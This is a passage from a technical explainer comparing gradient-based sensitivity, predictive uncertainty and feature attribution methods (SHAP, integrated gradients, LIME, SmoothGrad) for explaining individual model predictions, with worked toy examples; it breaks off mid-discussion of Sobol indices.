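# Explaining model predictions by local sensitivity and uncertainty, compared with feature attribution

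## What do sensitivity, uncertainty and attribution each say about a prediction?

A machine-learning model turns a list of measurements, called features, into a prediction. A bank's model, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and credit score to predict the probability of default. Training on past cases determines the rule that connects features to predictions. In a large neural network, this rule involves too many numbers for anyone to understand it by inspecting them, so researchers have built methods that explain a model after training. Some describe the model as a whole, while others explain one prediction at a time, which Du, Liu and Hu (2018) call local explanation in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*.

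There are two main kinds of local explanation. One varies the input slightly and records how the output, and the model's confidence in it, change. The other divides the prediction among the features, giving each a score for its contribution, usually relative to some reference case. These scores are called feature attributions. The two kinds are easy to confuse, partly because local methods in general are also called attribution methods, as Du and colleagues note. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) draws a more useful distinction between methods that approximate the model in a small region around the input and methods that use the model's behaviour on reference examples, which may be far from the input.

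Let $f$ be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ a single input with $p$ features. We can ask at least three questions about the prediction $f(x)$: how would the output change if a feature were slightly different, how uncertain is the output, and how much did each feature contribute compared with the reference case? None of the answers follows from the other two. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default. Ten more points of credit score might lower that to 29%, five equally good versions of the model might give her anywhere between 10% and 50%, and her credit score might account for 12 of the 15 percentage points by which her risk exceeds the average applicant's.

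### Slopes near an input

Calculus supplies the simplest measure of how the output changes nearby. Move feature $j$ by a small amount $h$, leave every other feature alone, and divide the change in the output by $h$. As $h$ shrinks to zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $e_j$ is a step of one unit in feature $j$ alone. The gradient, written $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of all $p$ partial derivatives. A positive derivative means that a small rise in the feature raises the output. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from this quantity, and where they want a single score per feature for a whole dataset they average its absolute value over the test inputs.

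The size of a derivative depends on the feature's units. If we measure income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its derivative becomes a thousand times larger, though the model's predictions stay the same. Ranking features by derivative therefore means little until the features share a scale.

A derivative also describes an infinitely small step, whereas real changes in a feature such as a credit score are finite. Studying realistic steps requires a neighbourhood, meaning a set of nearby inputs, or a probability distribution over them. Bilodeau and colleagues use the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$ for feature $x_j$, with a chosen radius $\delta$. In their experiments, they made 20 copies of an input and spread one feature's values evenly over an interval that extended a tenth of the feature's observed range to either side. One can then compare the outputs in the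 upper and lower halves of the interval, or compute the variance of the outputs, which can reveal changes that the slope at a single point misses. The right radius depends on the question, because a model may respond in opposite directions to a five-point and a hundred-point change in credit score.

### Baselines and the scores that depend on them

A feature's contribution is measured by comparison with the feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so someone has to choose a reference input, called the baseline $x'$, to represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks and, for text models, a vector of zeros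 in place of each word's numerical code. The baseline can also be a distribution $\mu$, such as the training data, in which case one averages over inputs $X$ drawn from it. None of these choices is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that black pixels are themselves features of an image, so using a black baseline conflates "unimportant" with "dark".

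SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Begin with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features, one at a time, to their actual values. Credit each feature with the change in output at the moment of its switch. That change can depend on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Two features have only two orders, and with a single baseline input the formula is short:

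$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x_2)\big].$$

The first bracketed term covers the order in which feature 1 switches before feature 2, and the second covers the reverse order. Swapping the two features gives $\phi_2$. With $p$ features, there is one bracketed term for each set $S$ of other features that might already have switched. Its weight is $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!/p!$, the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before the feature being explained. The number of such sets doubles with each added feature, so for large inputs practitioners estimate SHAP values from a sample of them.

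Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in the features that have not yet switched with values that are typical given the features already known. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, most software instead draws these values from the baseline distribution regardless of the known features, because this is much easier to compute. The two methods give the same results when the features are independent, but otherwise the second can run the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a person two metres tall who weighs twenty kilograms. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the second method, and "SHAP" refers to it from here on.

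Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the sudden switches with a gradual journey. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input, take the partial derivative at every point along it, average, and multiply by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

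In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, interprets the score as the cumulative sensitivity of the function along the line. This is accurate, and it shows how the method can use only slopes and still differ from the gradient at $x$, since most of the slopes are taken at other inputs.

SHAP and integrated gradients can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. SHAP assigns ½ to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to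 prefer one result to the other.

LIME works by imitation. To explain a prediction, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complicated one in the vicinity of the input. They first describe the input by a row of on-off switches: a word is present or absent, a patch of an image is intact or grey. They turn off random subsets of the switches, run the complicated model on each altered input $z$, and weight each result by how close $z$ is to $x$. The explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

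$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z'$ is the row of switches for $z$ (the prime does not mark a baseline here), $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. Usually $g$ is linear with only a few non-zero coefficients, and those coefficients are the scores.

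LIME can be closer to sensitivity or to attribution, depending on its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues class it as a local method and write it as a penalised linear regression on numerical inputs from a chosen distribution. If that distribution is a small neighbourhood of $x$, the weights estimate slopes. When the inputs are switches instead, "off" means that a reference value has replaced the feature, and the weights begin to resemble attributions. Lundberg and Lee prove that with one particular weighting of the switch patterns and no penalty, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values.

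Two requirements that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy will matter later. Completeness demands that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

SHAP attributions sum to the difference between the predictions at the input and the baseline because switching features from their baseline values to their input values, in any order, leads from the baseline to the input, so the changes along the way add up to the whole difference. Integrated gradients attributions also sum to this difference, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided that $f$ is smooth enough. The slopes that make up the gradient at one point need not.

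Here, linearity is used as Bilodeau and colleagues define it. It concerns models without interactions, in which the output is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, and requires the attribution of feature $j$ to depend only on $f_j$, as if $f_j$ were the entire model. Despite the name, the functions $f_j$ need not be linear. Sundararajan and colleagues also use the term for a different requirement, that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

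Completeness and linearity together determine the attributions of any model without interactions. Feature $j$ gets $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. For a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, this is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, a formula that Lundberg and Lee state for SHAP. The slope is $w_j$, so attribution and slope differ even in this simple case. For example, an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income, however steeply her risk depends on it.

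### How sure the model is

So far $f(x)$ has been a single number, but many models return a probability distribution over possible outcomes. The spread of this distribution is the predictive uncertainty. We can measure it by the variance or by the entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Spread can arise for two reasons. The outcome may be noisy, so that two applicants with identical files fare differently, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the data may not determine which model is right, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because more data reduce only epistemic uncertainty. As *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) explains, more data can improve the estimate of the noise but cannot remove it.

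A common way to get at both parts is an ensemble: several models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. Let $\theta$ label the members, and let member $\theta$ predict an outcome $Y$ with mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and noise variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. The law of total variance then gives the split, which *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) writes as

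$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the noise that the members report on average. The epistemic part is their disagreement about the mean.

Suppose three ensemble members predict 1, 2 and 3 for the same input, each with a noise variance of 0.5. Their average prediction is 2. The epistemic part is the average squared distance from 2, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The aleatoric part is 0.5, so the total is about 1.17. If more training data led all three members to predict 2, the total would fall to 0.5, and further data would not reduce it.

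For yes-or-no outcomes, the same predicted probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. If two ensemble members both give an applicant a 50% chance of default, each implies a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because they agree, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one member is certain that she will default and the other is certain that she won't, the average probability is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. A bank that sees only "50%" cannot distinguish the two cases. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) divides entropy in a similar way, defining the epistemic part as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

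Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both depend on the available features and the fitted model, so they aren't simply facts about the world. Depeweg and colleagues trace aleatoric uncertainty to unmeasured variables, and suggest that more refined measurements might explain some of it. They also write that an underfitted model would show high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and an overfitted one the opposite. In an ensemble, the epistemic part measures only disagreement among the members, so it is zero if all three members make the same error.

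Predictive uncertainty is also a single number for the whole input and is not broken down by feature. To relate it to the features, one has to treat it as an output and either compute its slope with respect to each feature or divide it among them.

### One function, different answers

A very small model is enough to show slopes and attributions coming apart. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad x = (1, 0), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

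The derivative in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the derivative in $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient at the input $(1,0)$ is $(0,1)$. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.1, but raising $x_1$ alone by any amount leaves the output at 0.

SHAP uses the outputs at the baseline, at the input, and at the mixtures of the two. Since $x_2$ is zero in both the baseline and the input, the only such points are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The output is 0 at each, so both attributions are 0. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the line of points $(\alpha, 0)$. The slope in $x_1$ is zero all along this line, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 0. The slope in $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which averages ½, but the formula multiplies this average by the change in $x_2$, which is zero, so the attribution to $x_2$ is also 0.

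So the slope in $x_2$ is 1 and its attribution is 0, and both are correct. The attributions divide up the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline, which is zero here. The gradient describes how a small change from $x$ would affect the output. Someone deciding whether to raise $x_2$ needs the gradient, and would be wrong to read the zero attribution as "this feature has no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attributions have this problem for most models that are at all complex.

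With the same function and input but a baseline of $(0, 1)$, SHAP and integrated gradients both give ½ to $x_1$ and −½ to $x_2$. The output at this baseline is still 0, so completeness still requires the attributions to sum to 0. But $x_2$ now has a negative attribution and a positive slope. The negative attribution can be read as the drop in output from moving $x_2$ from 1 to 0, which the rise in $x_1$ offset. It doesn't show what happens if $x_2$ increases from 0. The gradient doesn't depend on a baseline, so it is still $(0,1)$. Sarpong and Commey make a related point using the same function at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the baseline $(0,0)$ but gives $x_2$ everything from the baseline $(1,0)$, and they regard both results as valid answers to different comparisons.

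LIME's weights can match either the gradient or the attributions, depending on how it samples. If the samples scatter evenly and independently around $(1,0)$ and the penalty is negligible, the fitted weights are 0 and 1, the same as the gradient. If the samples come from setting features to zero, every sample is $(1,0)$ or $(0,0)$, the model returns 0 each time, and both weights are 0, the same as the attributions. Readers therefore need to know the sampling scheme to tell whether a LIME score measures sensitivity or attribution.

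The function $x_1 x_2$ alone returns one number with no measure of uncertainty, and neither its slopes nor its attributions show how reliable that number is.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature uses the word "sensitivity" in at least three senses. The oldest one discussed here comes from sensitivity analysis, where it means how much the output changes when a feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to name two axioms about attributions. Sensitivity(a) requires that a feature get a non-zero score whenever an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. Sensitivity(b) requires that a feature always get a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. The gradient is the standard measure of sensitivity in the first sense, yet it violates Sensitivity(a), because a function can be flat at the input and still have a different value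 at the baseline. *Explainable Deep Learning* uses the word both for output change and for the axioms within a few lines.

In statistics, sensitivity is the share of cases with some property that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cases without the property that it correctly rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues use the words this way for tests that try to infer a model's behaviour from its attributions. They add in a footnote that others use "sensitivity" to mean the effect of small perturbations on the attributions, or how stable an explanation is.

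From here on, "sensitivity" alone means local sensitivity, the change in a model's output when a feature changes near a given input. We call the statistical measures sensitivity and specificity the "true positive rate" and "true negative rate", and we refer to the two axioms as Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b).

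## What does the gradient at an input reveal?

Close to an input, a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one, and the gradient supplies the weights of that linear model. Let $h = (h_1, \dots, h_p)$ be a list of small changes, one for each feature. The first-order Taylor expansion splits the new output into the old output, a predicted change and an error:

$$f(x+h) = f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) + R(h).$$

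The size of the error $R(h)$ depends on how fast the gradient itself changes. Suppose that the gradients at any two points near $x$ differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the points. Now walk from $x$ to $x+h$ in a straight line of length $\|h\|$. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient has moved by at most $\beta t\|h\|$ from its starting value, and adding up the resulting errors over the whole walk gives

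$$|R(h)| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|h\|^2.$$

Halving the step therefore halves the predicted change but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are enough to predict the effect of very small changes.

The bound also shows how far a gradient can be trusted, which is farther for the direction of an effect than for its size. For a step of length $s$ along a gradient of length $g$, the predicted rise in the output is $gs$, and the output is certain to rise if $s < 2g/\beta$. With $g = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, that covers every step shorter than 0.5, but the actual rise is certain to be within 10% of the prediction only for steps up to 0.05.

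Many networks are not smooth, because their hidden units compute $\max(0, z)$, the ReLU function, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit switches between outputting zero and outputting $z$ when $z$ changes sign. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so the slope predicts changes in the output exactly. At a switch the slope can jump, and no finite $\beta$ accounts for the jump. Within the current linear piece, each unit's $z$ is also a linear function of the network's input, so the distance to that unit's switch is $|z|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z$. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius within which the slope is exact. Beyond that radius, the slope may still be roughly right, but it is not guaranteed to be.

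In large networks this radius can be tiny. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a short line of images whose two ends look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. This is one pixel in one image, but there is no reason to expect the derivatives of ReLU networks to vary more smoothly.

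### From dropping inputs to saliency maps

In the early 1990s, engineers used sensitivity analysis to find inputs that they could drop from small neural networks, by differentiating the networks with respect to their inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) separates this kind of screening, which concerns a whole system, from the later use of gradients to explain single predictions. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), an early example of the later use, treats the local gradient of a classifier as an "explanation vector" for one case.

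Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers. They reason that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion at the image and use the derivatives as the weights. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes them all in one pass. For each pixel, they keep the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels and display the result as an image called a saliency map. The brighter a pixel is, the more a small change to it can affect the class score.

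Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object, used colour-based segmentation to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but its network was trained without any boxes. Gradients evidently carry information about where an object is. However, the segmentation step also contributed to the result, and finding the object is a different task from finding the pixels that the network depends on.

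Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made clearer pictures for photographs, where the sign of the derivative depends on whether an object such as a ball is darker or lighter than its background. Explaining a bank's model usually requires the sign, because it shows whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the prediction.

Pixels share a scale, whereas the columns of a table usually don't. Suppose the default probability falls by 0.001 per point of credit score and by 0.000002 per dollar of income. The usual way to compare such slopes is to measure each feature in standard deviations, $u_j = (x_j - m_j)/s_j$, where $m_j$ is the feature's mean and $s_j$ its standard deviation. By the chain rule,

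$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_j} = s_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

If the standard deviation is 80 points for credit scores and $30,000 for incomes, the rescaled slopes are −0.08 and −0.06, so the two features matter about equally. Rescaling makes the slopes comparable, but a whole standard deviation may lie well outside the range where the linear approximation holds. A standard deviation also describes how much people differ from each other, so for an applicant who wants to know what to change, a better unit is the amount by which she could realistically change each feature.

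### When the slope is zero

The best argument for attribution over slopes is a one-line function from Sundararajan and colleagues:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

Suppose a model has a single feature $x$, and its output equals $x$ below 1 and stays at 1 from there upwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slopes between 0 and 2, which are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This is the only sensible attribution, since $x$ is the only feature and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

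This flattening, called saturation, occurs when further increases in a feature no longer change the model's output. If a bank's model stops lowering an applicant's estimated risk once her income passes $80,000, an applicant who earns $150,000 has an income slope of zero, though her income may be the reason she got the loan. In an image, the features that determined the prediction have slopes near zero, so the map misses them and instead highlights other features whose slopes are small but larger. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients do highlight irrelevant features in practice, and show a picture of a fireboat as an example.

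Multiplying each slope by the feature's value, a common variant called gradient × input, doesn't help when the slope is zero, because the product is also zero. Widening the neighbourhood can help. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* reports an experiment that took gradients from a smoothed copy of a classifier. With a narrow smoothing window, the gradients were zero deep inside each class, where a classifier tends to be most certain. With a wider window they pointed towards the other class, as hoped, but with an even wider one some pointed the wrong way.

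The zero slope is still correct, since a small change at $x = 2$ has no effect. The attribution is also 1 at $x = 1.1$ and at $x = 100$, so it can't distinguish an applicant just above the threshold from one far beyond it. But the gradient at the input can't explain why the output is 1 and not 0, however accurately we compute it.

In the toy function, the flat stretch contributes nothing to integrated gradients, but in real networks flat stretches can add noise. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tracked the output between a black baseline and the input for 100 photographs. On average, the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off, and the gradients were noisier in the flat stretches. Integrated gradients adds up that noise along with the useful slopes in the middle.

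### Which output to differentiate

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Saliency maps usually show the gradient of a logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. They also tried probabilities and found the results less striking.

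The drawback of that choice is that a logit's gradient can change while every prediction stays the same. Take two classes with logits $x$ and $-x$, and add $10x$ to both, which gives $11x$ and $9x$. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is still $2x$, so the probabilities don't change. But the slope of the first logit has gone from 1 to 11, and that of the second from −1 to 9. The second class still becomes less probable as $x$ rises, even though its logit now has a positive slope. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe more generally that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can give a logit's gradient any form without changing a single prediction. The training loss doesn't change either, so training doesn't directly favor one version over another.

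This does not affect the gradient of a probability or the gradient of the difference between two logits. The two gradients behave differently when the model is confident. In the example, the slope of the first class's probability is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that probability. It falls from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to about 0.005 at $x = 3$, where $p$ is about 0.998, while the slope of the logit difference stays at 2. With two classes, the ranking of features is the same either way, because the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies every feature's slope. With more than two, using the difference requires choosing which other class to compare with, and the meaning of the explanation depends partly on that choice.

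Saliency maps often look like the object in the picture, which is odd if a logit's gradient can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of an ordinary classifier also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients follow this hidden model. When they trained a classifier on small photographs with an extra penalty that improved the hidden model, the gradients became more structured. When they made the hidden model worse, the gradients became less structured. The penalty that improved the hidden model also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a map that outlines a dog may reflect what dogs look like more than what made the network choose "dog" over "wolf".

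### Several features at once

Each partial derivative describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed. For very small steps, the effects of the separate changes add up, so the partial derivatives are enough to predict the combined change. For larger steps, an interaction between features 1 and 2 contributes a term proportional to $h_1h_2$, which the predicted change omits and which is therefore part of the error $R(h)$.

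The loss can be total, and taking larger steps in one feature at a time need not repair it. Consider an applicant with two sources of income, either of which would cover her loan:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad x = (1, 1).$$

The slope with respect to each income is zero. Removing either income alone also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who varies one feature at a time would therefore conclude that neither income matters. SHAP and integrated gradients with baseline $(0,0)$ both assign ½ to each income, which at least shows that the incomes matter.

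Second derivatives measure interactions in smooth models, but in a ReLU network they are zero wherever they exist, since every piece is linear. The alternative is to change features jointly by finite amounts, but a thousand features form 499,500 pairs. The gradient reflects interactions only in that the slope of one feature can depend on the current values of the others. In the earlier example $x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ changes sign when $x_2$ does. The gradient at one input gives the current sign but does not show that it can change.

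### Averaging the slopes

If a slope fluctuates over distances too small to matter, an average of nearby slopes may be more useful. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input, computes the gradient, and averages over $n$ such copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k) \;\approx\; \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

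The right-hand side is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

When a function has a small, fast ripple, SmoothGrad's averaging improves predictions for large steps but worsens them for small ones. Let $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The output stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, whereas SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1. For a step of 0.1, the output rises by 0.095. SmoothGrad predicts 0.1, and the raw gradient predicts 1.1. For a step of 0.001, the output rises by 0.0094. SmoothGrad predicts only 0.001, while the raw gradient predicts 0.011, which is much closer. The noise level should therefore match the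 size of the change the user cares about.

Averaging also reduces the effect of saturation. In the one-feature example at $x = 2$, the average slope equals the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. That share is about 16% when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but practically zero when it is 0.2.

The evidence that SmoothGrad helps with images is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random pictures and judged its maps more coherent than those from raw gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that there was no ground truth, and that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may accurately show what the network relies on.

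In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat SmoothGrad as a filter that removes fast variation from the model before explaining it. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and the filtered model, summed over the data. Since the filtered model is rarely available, they estimate the gap from the change in the map's graininess. For a ReLU network trained on a small set of photographs, SmoothGrad lowered their measure of graininess from 0.390 to 0.286. They then trained the same architecture with a rounded version of ReLU. Its raw gradients scored 0.202, and SmoothGrad barely changed them. The estimate is crude, because two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels. By this measure, integrated gradients hardly differs from the raw gradient, though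 the two methods are used to answer different questions.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also cause problems. It can push a nearly white pixel past the maximum brightness, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to samples outside the valid range. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with five attribution methods, including their own, by revealing the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how quickly the network's confidence rose. SmoothGrad came last on all six networks. This is weaker evidence against SmoothGrad than it seems, because the test measures what pixels add when they were previously absent, which is what attribution methods are designed to measure. The comparison also left out raw gradients, so it can't show whether smoothing made the results worse.

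### How much a gradient tells about nearby inputs

The rippled function raises a more general doubt, since the slope at one point may give no information about the function at nearby points. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when a gradient is informative. Among all the functions that the model might be, it compares those that give the known output at $x$ with the subset that also has the reported gradient there. The gradient is informative if the subset is simpler, meaning less able, on average, to match random labels on random data points.

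If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is never informative. The proof takes a function that matches the random labels well and changes it inside a tiny ball around $x$ to give it the required gradient. The ball contains no data points, so the function matches the labels as well as before. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't rule out this construction, but also limiting how fast the gradient changes, the $\beta$ of the Taylor bound, does rule it out and makes gradients informative.

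Günther and colleagues conclude from this that local explanations are "meaningless" unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. That goes further than the theorem, since a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function, and the gradient is still exact at $x$ itself. The result doesn't favour attribution either, because they prove a similar one for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth. They propose reporting the gradient together with a radius and a value of $\beta$ that holds within it. A reader could then use the Taylor bound to work out how far to trust each slope. However, Myana and colleagues note that such constants are generally intractable for deep networks.

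Another way is to train models whose gradients behave better. Adversarial training, which fits a network to slightly altered inputs chosen to cause the largest errors, was meant to make networks robust but also gives them sparse, readable saliency maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why. If an attacker may move every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change in the output is, to first order,

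$$\epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|.$$

Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, and penalties of this form tend to push many terms to zero. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of ever more data and neurons and ever smaller attacks. Unlike SmoothGrad's map, the clean map here is the true gradient of the model in use. But it doesn't show which pixels matter to an ordinary network trained on the same data, which may rely on quite different ones.

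Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes either. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos with three variables, a short time ahead. With all three variables rescaled to unit variance, the network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the system's equations are known, they could compare the network's gradient with the true effect of a small change in each variable. The network's slopes could be furthest from the true ones in the states where its forecasts were best. Ordinary training penalises errors in the output but not in the slopes, so the slopes can be far off even when the outputs are close, as with the rippled function, whose values are never off by more than 0.01 but whose slope can be off by 10.

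## What does the spread of outputs around an input add?

A slope that is exact at the input can mislead a short distance away, as the rippled function showed. The alternative is to run the model on many nearby inputs and see how much its output varies. Choose a probability distribution around $x$, draw random inputs $X$ from it, and compute the variance of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)])^2\big].$$

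This variance differs from predictive uncertainty because the model returns a single number for each input, so all the spread comes from changing the input.

If we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature in the earlier example, $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,0)$, the output becomes $(1+\varepsilon_1)\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. The two terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.25 and 0.0625, so the output's variance is 0.3125.

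The gradient at the input accounts for the first term only. When the noise is small enough for the linear approximation to hold,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(X)] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\right)^2,$$

which gives 0.25 × (0² + 1²) = 0.25 in the example. Myana and colleagues use this approximation to justify weighting features by their squared slopes in their variant of integrated gradients. With very little noise, then, the variance holds less information than the gradient does, because squaring removes the signs.

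Sampling is worthwhile when the steps are large enough for the slopes to change, or when features matter only jointly. For the earlier applicant with two incomes, either of which would cover her loan, both slopes are zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one income produces an output variance of only 0.0014, but the same noise on both incomes produces 0.014, about five times the sum of the two separate effects.

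### Dividing the variance among features

Sobol indices divide the variance of the outputs among features and groups of features. Engineers use them to find the inputs that matter most in a simulation, usually varying those inputs over all their plausible values. For a local explanation, the features vary only within the neighbourhood of the input being explained.

If the features vary independently, any function with finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts:

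$$f(X) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j, X_k) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the average output, and $f_j(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_j] - f_0$ is what remains of feature $j$'s effect after averaging over the other features. The pair terms hold whatever two features do together beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger groups. Because the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total. The first-order Sobol index of a feature is the share that it explains alone, and its total Sobol index adds the shares of all the interactions it takes part in:

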